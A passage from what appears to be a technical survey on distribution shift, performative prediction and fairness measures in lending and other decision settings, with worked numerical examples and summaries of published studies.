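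The designer has to choose ρ without knowing the true response. Xue and Sun suggest listing the responses that seem possible and finding the smallest ρ that covers them all for the resulting model. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) builds the set of distributions directly from such a list. Each assumption about how much effort or money applicants need to change their features implies a shift in the data, and the designer trains for the worst of these shifts. The set therefore excludes distributions that none of the listed responses could produce.

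### Robust retraining

Sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence contain only distributions that reweight the kinds of case the nominal map already produces. If applicants respond in a way that creates new combinations of features, the true distribution falls outside the set however large ρ is. Sets based on the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance can include these combinations because they allow records to move to new feature values.

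In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a retraining method that can use such sets. In each round, the designer collects data under the current model, trains a new one for the worst case in a set around those data, and deploys it. The designer doesn't have to know the distribution map in advance. If the data's response to the model is weak enough, the method converges to a robustly stable model.

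Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the size of the set vary with the model and add a version that takes gradient steps instead of retraining fully each time. For each record ξ, their method looks for the altered record ζ that maximises

ℓ(θ, ζ) − λ(θ) · ‖ξ − ζ‖²

where ℓ is the loss and λ(θ) is a penalty for moving the record. The designer then updates the model using the altered records. A high penalty keeps them close to the originals, and so makes the method less robust. Wang and colleagues prove convergence when the data respond weakly and the loss is suitably curved. They also bound the distance between the robustly stable and robustly optimal models, and this bound grows in proportion to ε.

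Wang and colleagues also simulated applicants who changed three features in the Kaggle credit data. When applicants didn't respond at all, ordinary training was more accurate after deployment. At every positive response strength they tested, up to 80, their method and one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence were both more accurate than ordinary training. The accuracy of the Wasserstein method rose as the response grew stronger. They explain that the robust model pushed applicants into patterns that were easier to classify. Part of the gain therefore came from steering applicants, and the simulation left out the time and money they would spend making the changes.

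### Choosing a design

Kehrenberg and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on how well the designer knows the distribution map and how many resources it takes to sample from it. A lender that faces both kinds of shift also has to ask how much of the outside change it can observe or limit in advance.

| What the lender knows about outside shift | What it knows about the response to its policy | Suitable design | Main risk |
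|---|---|---|---|
| The new mix of applicants; outcomes given features are stable | There is no response | Importance weighting | Too few old records of people who are now common |
| Which groups may become more common | There is no response | Group DRO or balanced training data | Guarding against implausible populations |
| The new mix of applicants | The default rate at each interest rate, from a random comparison group | Weighting for the new mix, with a separate prediction for each decision | Prices also change who applies |
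| It is slow | The response is weak, but its form is unknown | Regular retraining | Lagging behind a steady trend |
| It is slow | The response is strong and of unknown form, but outcomes arrive quickly | Trying slightly different models on random halves of the population | Many rounds of trials, and harmful steering |
| A limit on its size | The rough form of the response | DRO around the distribution map | A set that is too small or too large |
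| Recent data, but few or noisy records | The response is weak, but its form is unknown | Robust retraining | A stable model that is far from the best one |
| It is fast and unpredictable | Almost nothing | Small policy changes, with a random group kept on the old policy | Slow learning, and effects that reach both groups |

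## Keeping decisions fair under shift from outside

A model that treated two groups alike on last year's records may not do so on this year's applicants, even if nobody has changed it. Demographic parity compares averages over everyone in each group, equalised odds over each group's defaulters and repayers, and predictive parity over the members of each group who received a certain prediction. If the make-up of one of these sets changes in only one group, the averages move apart.

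### Which measure moves under which shift

Suppose the lender's customers belong to two groups that start out identical, each with the original 80/20 mix of higher and lower incomes. The model predicts default for every lower-income borrower and repayment for everyone else, so it meets all three measures. Then something outside the lender's control raises one group's default rate from 8% to 11%. There are several ways this could happen:

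- A rival bank draws off the group's higher-income members and leaves a 60/40 mix (covariate shift).
- Default becomes more common, but the income mix among defaulters and among repayers stays the same (label shift).
- A large employer closes, and default among the group's lower-income members rises from 20% to 35% (concept shift).

The other group stays as it was in the first row.

| | Predicted to default | True positive rate | False positive rate | Default predictions that are right | Repayment predictions that are right |
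|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 20% | 50% | 17% | 20% | 95% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 73% | 36% | 20% | 95% |
| Label shift | 21% | 50% | 17% | 26% | 93% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 64% | 15% | 35% | 95% |

The covariate shift preserves predictive parity, the label shift preserves equalised odds, and the concept shift preserves demographic parity. Predictive parity holds here only because each prediction covers a single income band. With more features, the mix of people who receive the same prediction could also change.

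*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the general conditions under which a model's fairness gaps stay the same in a new population. The gap in demographic parity stays the same if the model's inputs have the same distribution as before within each group. The gap in equalised odds stays the same if the inputs have the same distribution as before within each combination of group and outcome.

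The groups can also change in size, which *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* calls demographic shift. If the people within each group stay the same, none of the three measures changes, because the lender calculates each one group by group. But a gap between groups can appear when some other characteristic, such as age, changes within a group. Suppose a model flags 20% of men at any age, 10% of younger women and 30% of older women. If half of the women are older, it flags 20% of each sex. In a region where 80% of the women are older, it flags 26% of women and still 20% of men.

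### When default becomes more common in one group

Label shift within a group is easiest to follow with a more accurate model. Suppose the model flags 80% of the people who will default and 20% of those who will repay, in both groups, and the default rate in one group rises from 30% to 50%. The share of that group predicted to default then rises from 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The accuracy of default predictions rises from 0.24/0.38 = 63% to 80%, while the accuracy of repayment predictions falls from 90% to 80%. If the other group's default rate is still 30%, the model now misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points and predictive parity by up to 17. It still meets equalised odds exactly, because it still flags 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers in each group.

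Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this holds for any model with fixed thresholds, as long as the features of defaulters and of repayers keep the same distribution within each group. The share of a group predicted to default is then

FPR + π · (TPR − FPR)

where π is the group's default rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. In the example, each extra point of default adds 0.6 points to the share flagged. A model that separates defaulters from repayers better has a larger TPR − FPR, so its demographic parity is more exposed to this kind of shift.

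Demographic parity can hold both before and after such a shift only if the model is no better than chance in either group, or if the change in π multiplied by TPR − FPR is the same in both. For example, if TPR − FPR is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, a 10-point rise in the first group's default rate would have to be matched by a 15-point rise in the second's.

A lender that needs demographic parity can restore it without waiting for new outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan's method has three steps:

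1. Estimate each group's new default rate. One way is to solve the formula above for π. If the model now flags 50% of a group, π = (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 50%.
2. Update each person's predicted chance of default. When a group's default rate goes from 30% to 50%, its odds of default go from 3/7 to 1, so the method multiplies each member's predicted odds by 7/3. A prediction of 40% becomes 61%.
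3. Choose a threshold for each group so that the model flags the same share of both, at the level with the lowest estimated error.

The lender needs the features and group membership of new applicants, and it must be able to apply different thresholds to different groups. In simulations, about 500 new people per group were enough to bring the gap in demographic parity below five points.

In one simulation, the outcome rates in two groups swapped from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. Without a correction, the gap in demographic parity was 10.6 points. The method reduced it to 2.0 points and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0%. But almost all of the reduction in the gap came from choosing new thresholds on the new applicants, since doing this without updating the predictions reduced the gap to 2.3 points. The shift had not affected the equalised odds gap, here the sum of the differences in true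 and false positive rates, but the correction raised it from 0.03 to 0.15.

On census income data, the method reduced a gap of 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan had resampled the data to fit their assumption, so the result doesn't show how often real shifts fit it. A poor fit would be hard to notice. In the first example, the model still flags 20% of the group after the employer closure, so step 1 would return the old default rate of 8% when the true rate is 11%.

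### Using the features of the new applicants

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can correct a fairness measure in the same way as it corrects a default rate. Demographic parity doesn't need the weights, because it depends only on predictions, but equalised odds does. For each group, the estimated true positive rate in the new population is

E_P[w(X) · Ŷ · Y | G] / E_P[w(X) · Y | G]

where P is the old data and w(x) is the usual importance weight, calculated within the group. In the covariate shift above, the old records contain four defaulters from each income band per hundred people. The weights of 0.75 and 2 turn these into three and eight, so the estimate is 8/11, or 73%, as in the table. The lender can then train a model under the condition that these weighted rates be equal across groups.

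This estimate is less stable than a weighted default rate because it uses only the group's defaulters. A group with 1,000 old records and an 8% default rate has 80 defaulters, and a few of them may carry most of the weight.

Worst-case training is an alternative that avoids multiplying records by large weights. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a predictor against an adversary, which assigns each new applicant a probability of each outcome so as to make the predictor's loss as high as possible. These probabilities must match the old records on certain averages, such as the average income of people who repaid. The predictor minimises its loss on the assigned outcomes, plus a penalty for any difference between the groups' true positive rates.

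The method makes predictions more cautious for people who are poorly represented in the old data. Without the fairness penalty, it multiplies each person's log-odds by how common similar people were in the old data relative to the new. Someone with log-odds of 2 would normally get a prediction of 88%. If similar people are four times as common in the new data as in the old, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the prediction falls to 62%.

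Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including criminal records and German credit data, each under three strengths of shift. It had the smallest average gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 tests, against six alternatives that included weighted fair training. In four of those ten, its prediction error also matched or beat that of the best alternative. The team created the shifts by sampling the data unevenly, and the datasets were small, with 452 to 6,167 people each. On the drug use data, where the method did badly under the mildest shift, its results were very sensitive to errors in the estimated ratio of old to new frequencies.

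### Preparing before anyone applies

A lender about to enter a new region has no applicants there yet, but it can use what it knows about how the region is likely to differ. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses such knowledge, in the form of a causal graph, to select a set of features that meets two conditions. First, the chance of the outcome given those features must be the same everywhere, which keeps the model accurate. Second, for equalised odds, the features must have the same distribution everywhere among people with the same group and outcome, which keeps the model fair. Among the sets that meet both conditions according to the graph, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest error on the old data and trains a model on it with an ordinary fairness constraint. If no set qualifies, it returns no model.

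Their simplified example predicts flu from a person's exposure to the virus, age group and temperature. Clinics differ in how well they measure temperature and in how many children they see. In a simulation, dropping temperature kept the model accurate at new clinics but increased unfairness between age groups. Adding a fairness constraint at the original clinic then removed most of this unfairness, and the benefit carried over to the new clinics. When clinics differed only slightly, the model was less accurate than it could have been, because it was designed for a larger shift.

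Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury from about 24,000 intensive care records. They halved the number of women in the training data and deleted a blood test from half of the test records. Their method, which left out that blood test, reduced the largest violation of equalised odds by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. They acknowledge that the deleted values make it hard to separate the effect of their method from the effect of how they filled in missing data.

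The second condition rules out many shifts that matter to lenders. If income directly affects default, a change in a group's income mix also changes the mix among both its defaulters and its repayers. The method therefore can't guarantee equalised odds under the covariate shift in the table, even though the default rate in each income band stays the same.

Another approach is to test a finished model for the populations it might be used on. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues developed such a test, called Shifty, in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). It assumes demographic shift, meaning that only the proportions of different groups change. The lender needs no records from the new region, but it must know the group proportions there or a range for each. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains that Shifty trains a fair model on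 one part of the old data, then uses the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the model's unfairness in the new population. It returns the model only if this limit is acceptable.

Suppose the lender in the example of men and women expects between 40% and 80% of the women in a new region to be older. Its model would flag between 18% and 26% of the women, compared with 20% of men, so the largest gap would be six points. The model would pass only if the lender tolerated a gap of six points plus a margin for sampling error.

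Sometimes a lender wants to know how bad things could get without specifying the new population at all. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate this for any existing model from a limit on how far each group's data can move. For label shift with two groups, the result is

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ · |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ · |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

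where the gap is in demographic parity and B is the most that a group's default rate can change. With the 0.8/0.2 model, a possible change of 20 points in one group adds at most 12 points to the gap, exactly the change in the earlier example. If both groups could move by 20 points, the bound would be 24 points, but the gap would reach that size only if one group's default rate rose and the other's fell.

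For covariate shift, each group adds √(β(1 − β) · V) to the bound, where β is the share of the group that the model predicts will default and V is the variance of the importance weights in the old data. In the table's covariate shift example, β is 0.2 and V is 0.25, which gives 20 points. This again equals the actual change in the share predicted to default, from 20% to 40%, though with more features the change would usually be smaller than the bound.

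Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million US census records. Changes within a state between 2014 and 2018 looked more like label shift, and the bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and the bound on demographic parity was useful only for some of the thresholds they tried.

### From California to eleven other states

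*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, September 2026) compares several fair methods on real differences between states. It starts from the share of a whole population that receives a positive prediction. If a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of people in group 0 and 40% of people in group 1, this share is 0.8 − 0.4π, where π is now the proportion of the population in group 1. The slope's size, 0.4, is the gap in demographic parity, so a model meets demographic parity exactly when changing the mix of groups does not change its overall rate of positive predictions.

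Their method goes further and keeps that rate close to a chosen target. It trains 30 simple models on versions of the data with different group proportions and adds some artificial ones for variety. It then averages the models, weighting them to keep the loss low and the rate near the target for every mix of groups within a range. It needs no data from the new population.

The team trained each method on 80,000 Californians to predict whether a person had a high income. They used three more states for tuning and 11 others for testing, and between 68% and 95% of residents in the test states were White. The models didn't use a person's race as an input when predicting. The table gives the results for demographic parity by race, with accuracy and the gap averaged over the states. The last column shows how far the rate of positive predictions was from the target in the worst state.

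| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups (points) | Distance from target in worst state (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Training with a fairness constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |
| Averaged models, worst-case objective | 75.8% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Averaged models, Taturyan and colleagues' method | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |

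Fairness achieved in California carried over only partly to other states. The constrained model was trained with a tolerance of 0.01, but its gap in the other states averaged almost eight points. Shifty came closest to equal treatment but lost ten points of accuracy. In separate tests on two smaller datasets, Shifty returned no model in up to half of the runs at a given tolerance.

Taturyan and colleagues' method stayed closest to the target rate, as they designed it to. Its gap between groups was not the smallest, but it varied much less between runs than the gap for the method that adjusts predictions after training. In a second experiment, which aimed for equal true positive rates, their method reduced the gap to 2.2 points, compared with 8.1 for ordinary training and 3.6 for training with a constraint.

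A steady rate of positive predictions isn't always desirable. If incomes are lower in one state, an accurate model should predict fewer high incomes there. The states also differed in more than their racial mix. The ordinary model's rate depended less on a state's share of White residents than the new method's did, which would not happen if only the sizes of the groups had changed.

### Why medical shifts defeat single remedies

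Several shifts can occur together in medical data. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same clinics and 12.86 percentage points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

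To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph in which age and sex affect a person's skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. They then tested each variable separately, after weighting the data so that its causes had the same distribution in both places. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one place than in the other, and the photographs differed between the places even for patients with the same condition. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. It violates the conditions under which demographic parity or equalised odds carries over from one place to the other.

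In their second case, a model predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on 80% of a set of 17,641 patients from general units, kept the rest for tuning and testing, and also tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. Its accuracy differed by about seven points between age groups in both, but it did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. They then adjusted the predictions to give equalised odds by age in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points. But the adjustment was fitted to a pattern of errors that the cardiac patients didn't share, and in the cardiac units the gap grew to 11.4 points and the violation of equalised odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

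Selecting features wouldn't have helped either. The reason for admission influenced every other variable, and the model had no record of it, so Singh and colleagues' conditions would have left no features to use. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, testing what differs there, and monitoring fairness after release. Their tests need a sizable number of cases, and a test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none.

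Later methods have only partly closed this gap. Chen and colleagues point out that a lender can't bound the effect of a compound shift by adding the bounds for covariate and label shift, unless it knows something about the population in between. Asiaee and Aryan's correction can handle changes in both group sizes and outcome rates, but it still requires the distribution of features within each group and outcome to stay the same, which was not true of the Colombian photographs.

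### What these methods assume about the cause

Most of this work treats the new population as fixed while the designer chooses a model. Singh and colleagues mention that a deployed model can change later data, for instance by sending police to certain areas, but in their causal graphs the difference between populations comes from a variable that the model can't affect. Rezaei and colleagues judge every candidate model on the same sample from the new population. Asiaee and Aryan estimate outcome rates and then choose thresholds, assuming that the new thresholds don't change those rates. That assumption can fail for a lender whose thresholds decide who pays a higher interest rate.

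Chen and colleagues are an exception, because their bound holds whatever causes the shift. They apply it to applicants who change their features in response to a model. But to use the bound, the lender must know how far each group's data could shift under the policy it is considering, and records from an earlier policy may not contain that information.

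## Fairness measures when decisions change outcomes

A factory closure can raise one group's default rate so that a lender's model no longer satisfies a fairness measure. The lender's own decisions can have the same effect, even if it deals with the same people. Mishler and Dalmasso prove this for predictive parity and equalised odds. In their proof, only the decisions change when the model is deployed, while each person's features, prediction and potential outcome under each decision stay the same.

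### How new decisions break a fair model

For people in group g with features x, let π_t be the share who receive a given decision at time t. Let μ₁ be their outcome rate with that decision and μ₀ their rate without it. As with the lender's two interest rates, their observed outcome rate is a weighted average, π_t · μ₁ + (1 − π_t) · μ₀. In a fixed population only π can change, so when π goes from π_pre to π_post, the observed rate changes by (π_post − π_pre) · (μ₁ − μ₀).

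The share of a group's positive predictions that prove right is the average outcome rate among its members with a positive prediction. Deployment therefore changes that share by

E[(π_post − π_pre) · (μ₁ − μ₀) | Ŷ = 1, G = g]

For negative predictions, the average is over members with Ŷ = 0 and the sign is reversed. If predictive parity held before deployment, it holds afterwards only if each of these averages is the same in both groups. Parity can fail because decisions change more for one group, or because one group responds more to the same change. Equalised odds can fail for the same reasons, since people's outcomes determine whether they count towards the true or false positive rate.

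The proof shows only that a model that is fair at training can become unfair after deployment. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, describe the result as showing that such a model must become unfair.

### A violation caused by helping

In Mishler and Dalmasso's example, a lender offers a loan that helps people buy a home. The good outcome, Y = 1, is becoming a homeowner within a set time. In group 0, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group 1. Without the loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants become homeowners. The loan multiplies the odds by ten, raising these figures to 81% and 98%. At first, the lender approves 30% of low-income and 80% of high-income applicants in both groups.

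Suppose the model predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners and low-income applicants won't. In each group, 45.3% of low-income applicants (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81%) become homeowners, so 54.7% of the negative predictions are right. Loan officers then approve more low-income applicants in group 1, perhaps as a form of affirmative action. If they approve 90% of these applicants, 76.0% become homeowners, and only 24.0% of the negative predictions for group 1 are right.

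| | Group 0 | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants who get the loan | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Negative predictions that prove right | 54.7% | 54.7% | 24.0% |
| Positive predictions that prove right | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| All predictions that prove right | 86.2% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Applicants who become homeowners | 84.3% | 74.6% | 86.8% |

The model has become unfair by the standard of predictive parity, but only because the lender helped group 1. The lender could restore predictive parity equally well by giving group 0 the same help or by taking the extra loans away from group 1.

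The measure can also improve when a decision makes a group worse off. Suppose a lender predicts that all lower-income borrowers will default, then charges those in one group a higher interest rate, which raises their default rate from 20% to 35%. The lender's predictions for those borrowers are now correct 35% of the time instead of 20%.

Predictive parity is still useful for interpreting predictions. For example, a loan officer should know that a negative prediction is now wrong about three times in four for group 1. But a change in the measure is poor evidence of how the lender treats each group, unless the lender also reports the decisions and outcomes that produced it.

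Equalised odds can stop holding in a similar way. Mishler and Dalmasso's second model predicts home ownership from a feature unrelated to it. In both groups, it gives a positive prediction to 31% of future homeowners and 31% of everyone else, so it meets equalised odds but is useless. If the lender then approves everyone in group 1 with a positive prediction, the model gives positive predictions to 35% of that group's homeowners and 14% of its other members. It has become informative for group 1 because the loans follow its predictions.

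### Which measures survive which shift

The results are different when an outside change makes an outcome more common in one group but does not change the features of people with each outcome. Asiaee and Aryan showed that equalised odds still holds after that shift, while demographic parity can change.

| Measure | An outcome becomes more or less common within groups, for outside reasons | Decisions change outcomes in a fixed population |
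|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Can drift, because people with one outcome are more likely to get a positive prediction, and their share of the group changes | Survives, because predictions depend only on features, which stay the same |
| Equalised odds | Survives, because people with a given outcome have the same features as before | Can drift, because decisions change which people have each outcome |
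| Predictive parity | Can drift, because the mix of outcomes behind each prediction changes | Can drift, because people with the same prediction now have different outcomes |

Which fairness measures a shift breaks depends more on the shift's form than on its cause. An outside event, such as a factory closure that raises default among lower-income borrowers, leaves demographic parity intact. A lender's own prices can break demographic parity if they change the mix of applicants in one group. The lender therefore needs to know the form of the shift to decide which measures to recheck, and its cause to decide how to respond.

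Zezulka and Genin mention that some researchers recommend demographic parity because changes in outcomes don't affect it. This is also a drawback, since a lender could double one group's default rate without changing the measure.

The effect of decisions on outcomes can also make two otherwise incompatible measures compatible. Outside special cases, equalised odds and predictive parity can't both hold when groups have different outcome rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that this result treats people's behaviour as fixed. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, partly based on how an institution will classify them and the consequences. The institution first randomises some classifications so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the reward or penalty in each group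 until the groups comply at the same rate, so both measures hold.

Satisfying both measures may require different consequences for people with the same classification. A tax authority, for example, might have to fine one group more than another for the same finding. Penn and Patty don't recommend this. They show that equal consequences are sometimes compatible with both measures, but not always.

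### Measuring fairness against the outcome without intervention

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* proposes replacing the observed outcome Y with Y(0), the potential outcome under a baseline decision, which is usually to do nothing. *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0), G) to be the same in every group. *Counterfactual predictive parity* requires the same of P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ, G).

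These measures stay stable in Mishler and Dalmasso's setting because neither Ŷ nor Y(0) depends on the decisions people receive. In the home loan example, 70% of low-income applicants would not have become homeowners without the loan. By the counterfactual measure, 70% of negative predictions are therefore correct in both groups, whether the lender approves 30% or 90% of these applicants.

The proposal includes an example in which a model perfectly predicts which pupils would fail an exam without a tutor, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. Only boys can attend, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. If 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail without help, and 20 of those 30 boys get a tutor, then 90 boys pass, including 20 who were predicted to fail. The observed false positive rate is therefore 22% for boys and zero for girls. The model looks biased against boys,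 but all 20 false positives are boys who passed because they had a tutor. Measured against Y(0), the outcome without a tutor, the rate is zero for both groups.

Measuring fairness on observed outcomes can also hide unfairness. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, imagine a school district where 60% of the minority pupils who need a tutor already have one, compared with 40% of the majority pupils who do. A new model flags 80% of pupils who failed and 10% of those who passed, in both groups, so it meets ordinary equalised odds. But if tutoring always works, pupils who needed a tutor and had one are recorded as passing. The model flags only 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 52% of the majority pupils who do. If the district tutored only flagged pupils, the share of minority pupils in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to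 38%.

Equalising the wrong error measure across groups can create a disparity. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* tested this on simulated data in which two groups had the same risk without treatment, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received treatment. The original model's errors were equally large for both groups when measured against Y(0), the outcome without treatment. After an adjustment that equalised errors on observed outcomes, the model underestimated risk more for people who needed treatment in the less-treated group than for those in the other group.

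Mishler and colleagues developed a method that adjusts an existing model to meet the counterfactual standard. It changes some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and original prediction. They tested it on data from 5,278 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending.

| Estimated error if released | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
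|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The method changed 9% of the predictions and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. The gap in false positive rates closed mainly because the rate for white defendants rose by 18 percentage points, while the rate for Black defendants fell by four. Mishler and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not as evidence about COMPAS. The data didn't record who was released before trial, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days as released.

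### Objections to the counterfactual measures

The measures may be stable, but estimating Y(0) for people who received the intervention requires the same assumptions as predicting the outcome under each decision. One is that the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* calls this assumption "untestable". If social workers investigated families because of something they heard on the phone but didn't record, the estimated error rates could be wrong in different ways for different groups.

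Another assumption is that people of every kind have some chance of receiving no intervention. Mishler and colleagues removed about 20% of calls from their child welfare data because those calls were almost certain to be investigated. Their results therefore don't cover those families, although the results changed little when the calls were included. Deploying a model can make this problem worse if the organisation then intervenes in every case the model flags.

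The problem is harder in networks because one person's treatment can affect others. *COPF* (2026), a framework for recommending links in changing networks, relies on exploration with recorded probabilities because the counterfactual quantities may not be identifiable from ordinary logs.

A counterfactual measure can also change when the population changes. If a recession reduced the share of low-income applicants in group 1 who could buy a home without a loan, say from 30% to 20%, then 80% of the negative predictions for that group would be right, compared with 70% in group 0. A policy that changed later applicants' savings or job prospects could have the same effect. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that in such cases, a trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's losses that was measured before deployment may not persist afterwards.

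Using only Y(0) also leaves out whether the intervention works. Suppose that boys and girls are equally likely to fail without a tutor, but the tutor helps only boys. A model can meet counterfactual equalised odds perfectly while girls gain nothing. A stricter standard, *principal fairness*, compares people who share both potential outcomes, the one with the intervention and the one without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for one person, so principal fairness requires even stronger assumptions.

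Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to using any of these standards as a constraint on decisions. They consider a college that wants more graduates and a more diverse student body. They prove that if its admissions policy must satisfy counterfactual equalised odds, counterfactual predictive parity or principal fairness, another policy would almost always give it more of both. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions are a negligible part of all possible populations. The proof concerns decisions, so it is less of a problem for someone who uses the measures only to audit predictions.

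### Judging fairness by who benefits

Zezulka and Genin ask how a policy would change the distribution of social goods, such as jobs, and argue that the fairness of predictions is the wrong thing to measure. Predictions of long-term unemployment can support opposite policies. The employment service in Flanders uses them to contact people at high risk first, while a proposed Austrian system would give those with the worst prospects only limited support. The same model could serve either policy, so the fairness of its predictions can't show whether the policy is fair.

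They estimate a group's outcome rate after deployment from older records:

P_post(Y = 1 | g) = Σ P_pre(Y = 1 | x, d, g) · P_pre(x | g) · P_post(d | x, g)

The sum runs over all features x and decisions d. The first two terms come from the records and the third from the proposed policy. Like the counterfactual measures, this calculation requires that no unrecorded factor affected both decisions and outcomes. It also requires that each kind of person has received each proposed decision in the past, that programmes remain as effective as before, and that the mix of people stays the same.

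Zezulka and Genin applied the formula to 2003 Swiss records of 64,296 unemployed people. They trained their models on half of the people and simulated policies on the other half. They defined long-term unemployment as at least 12 months without work after a programme began. In the results below, people were assigned in order of predicted risk, highest first, and each went to the available programme with the greatest estimated benefit. The constrained scores were meant to give women and men equal true positive rates.

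| Programme places | Risk scores | Women unemployed long-term | Men unemployed long-term | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing number, actual allocation | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Existing number | Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Existing number | Constrained | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | Unconstrained | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Constrained | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

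Women had a higher risk of long-term unemployment, so the unconstrained scores gave them more of the places on effective programmes. The constraint lowered their scores towards those of men, so some of those places went to men. Demographic parity also led to larger gaps between women and men than the unconstrained scores did. The Austrian approach, which puts people with the highest and lowest risk last, reduced overall unemployment no more than the Flemish one and left a slightly larger gap.

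With the existing number of places, the differences are small, and Zezulka and Genin didn't account for uncertainty in the estimated effects of the programmes. The differences are larger with five times as many places, but for that result they assumed that a programme works equally well at any size. It might not if a course helps one person get a job that another would otherwise have taken. They also tested only two constraints, demographic parity and equal true positive rates, so we don't know how counterfactual equalised odds would have performed.

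Even so, it gives an example in which making predictions fairer could leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Mishler and colleagues, who developed a method for fair predictions, likewise think fair predictions should come second to fair decisions and the effects of those decisions on people.

Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that their assumption of an unchanged mix of people is strictly false, since some people who find work will later lose it and return to the unemployed pool with a different employment history. They hope the effect is small, because far more people are employed than unemployed at any time.

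## Fairness when decisions change the population over time

People who have been through one decision often come back for another. Borrowers who repaid return with better credit scores, those who defaulted return with worse scores, and some refused applicants never return. A rule that treats two groups equally this year therefore helps determine who applies next year and how creditworthy they are.

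### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, follow this process through a single round of lending. Let ρ be an applicant's chance of repaying. In their experiment, repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 150, so a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

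A loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the probability of repayment, ρ, is above 67%. Refused applicants keep their current score. The lender breaks even at 80% if a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four. When ρ is between 67% and 80%, a loan loses the lender money on average but raises the borrower's score. Below 67%, it loses the lender money and lowers the borrower's score.

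Suppose that in the smaller of two groups, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance, 20% have a 40% chance, and the remaining 40% have a 20% chance. In the larger group, 70% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 20% chance. A lender that maximises profit approves only people with a 90% chance, who make up 20% of the smaller group and 70% of the larger one.

Demographic parity, applied to loans, requires equal approval rates. The lender picks the most profitable common rate, which depends on the relative size of the groups. If the larger group is five times as big, raising the rate from 40% to 60% earns 2.5 units in the larger group for every two lost in the smaller, so the lender raises it. The lender stops at 60% because above that rate it loses three units on each new borrower from the smaller group.

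| Rule | Share of smaller group approved | Average change in its scores |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal approval rates, larger group twice as big | 40% | +12.0 |
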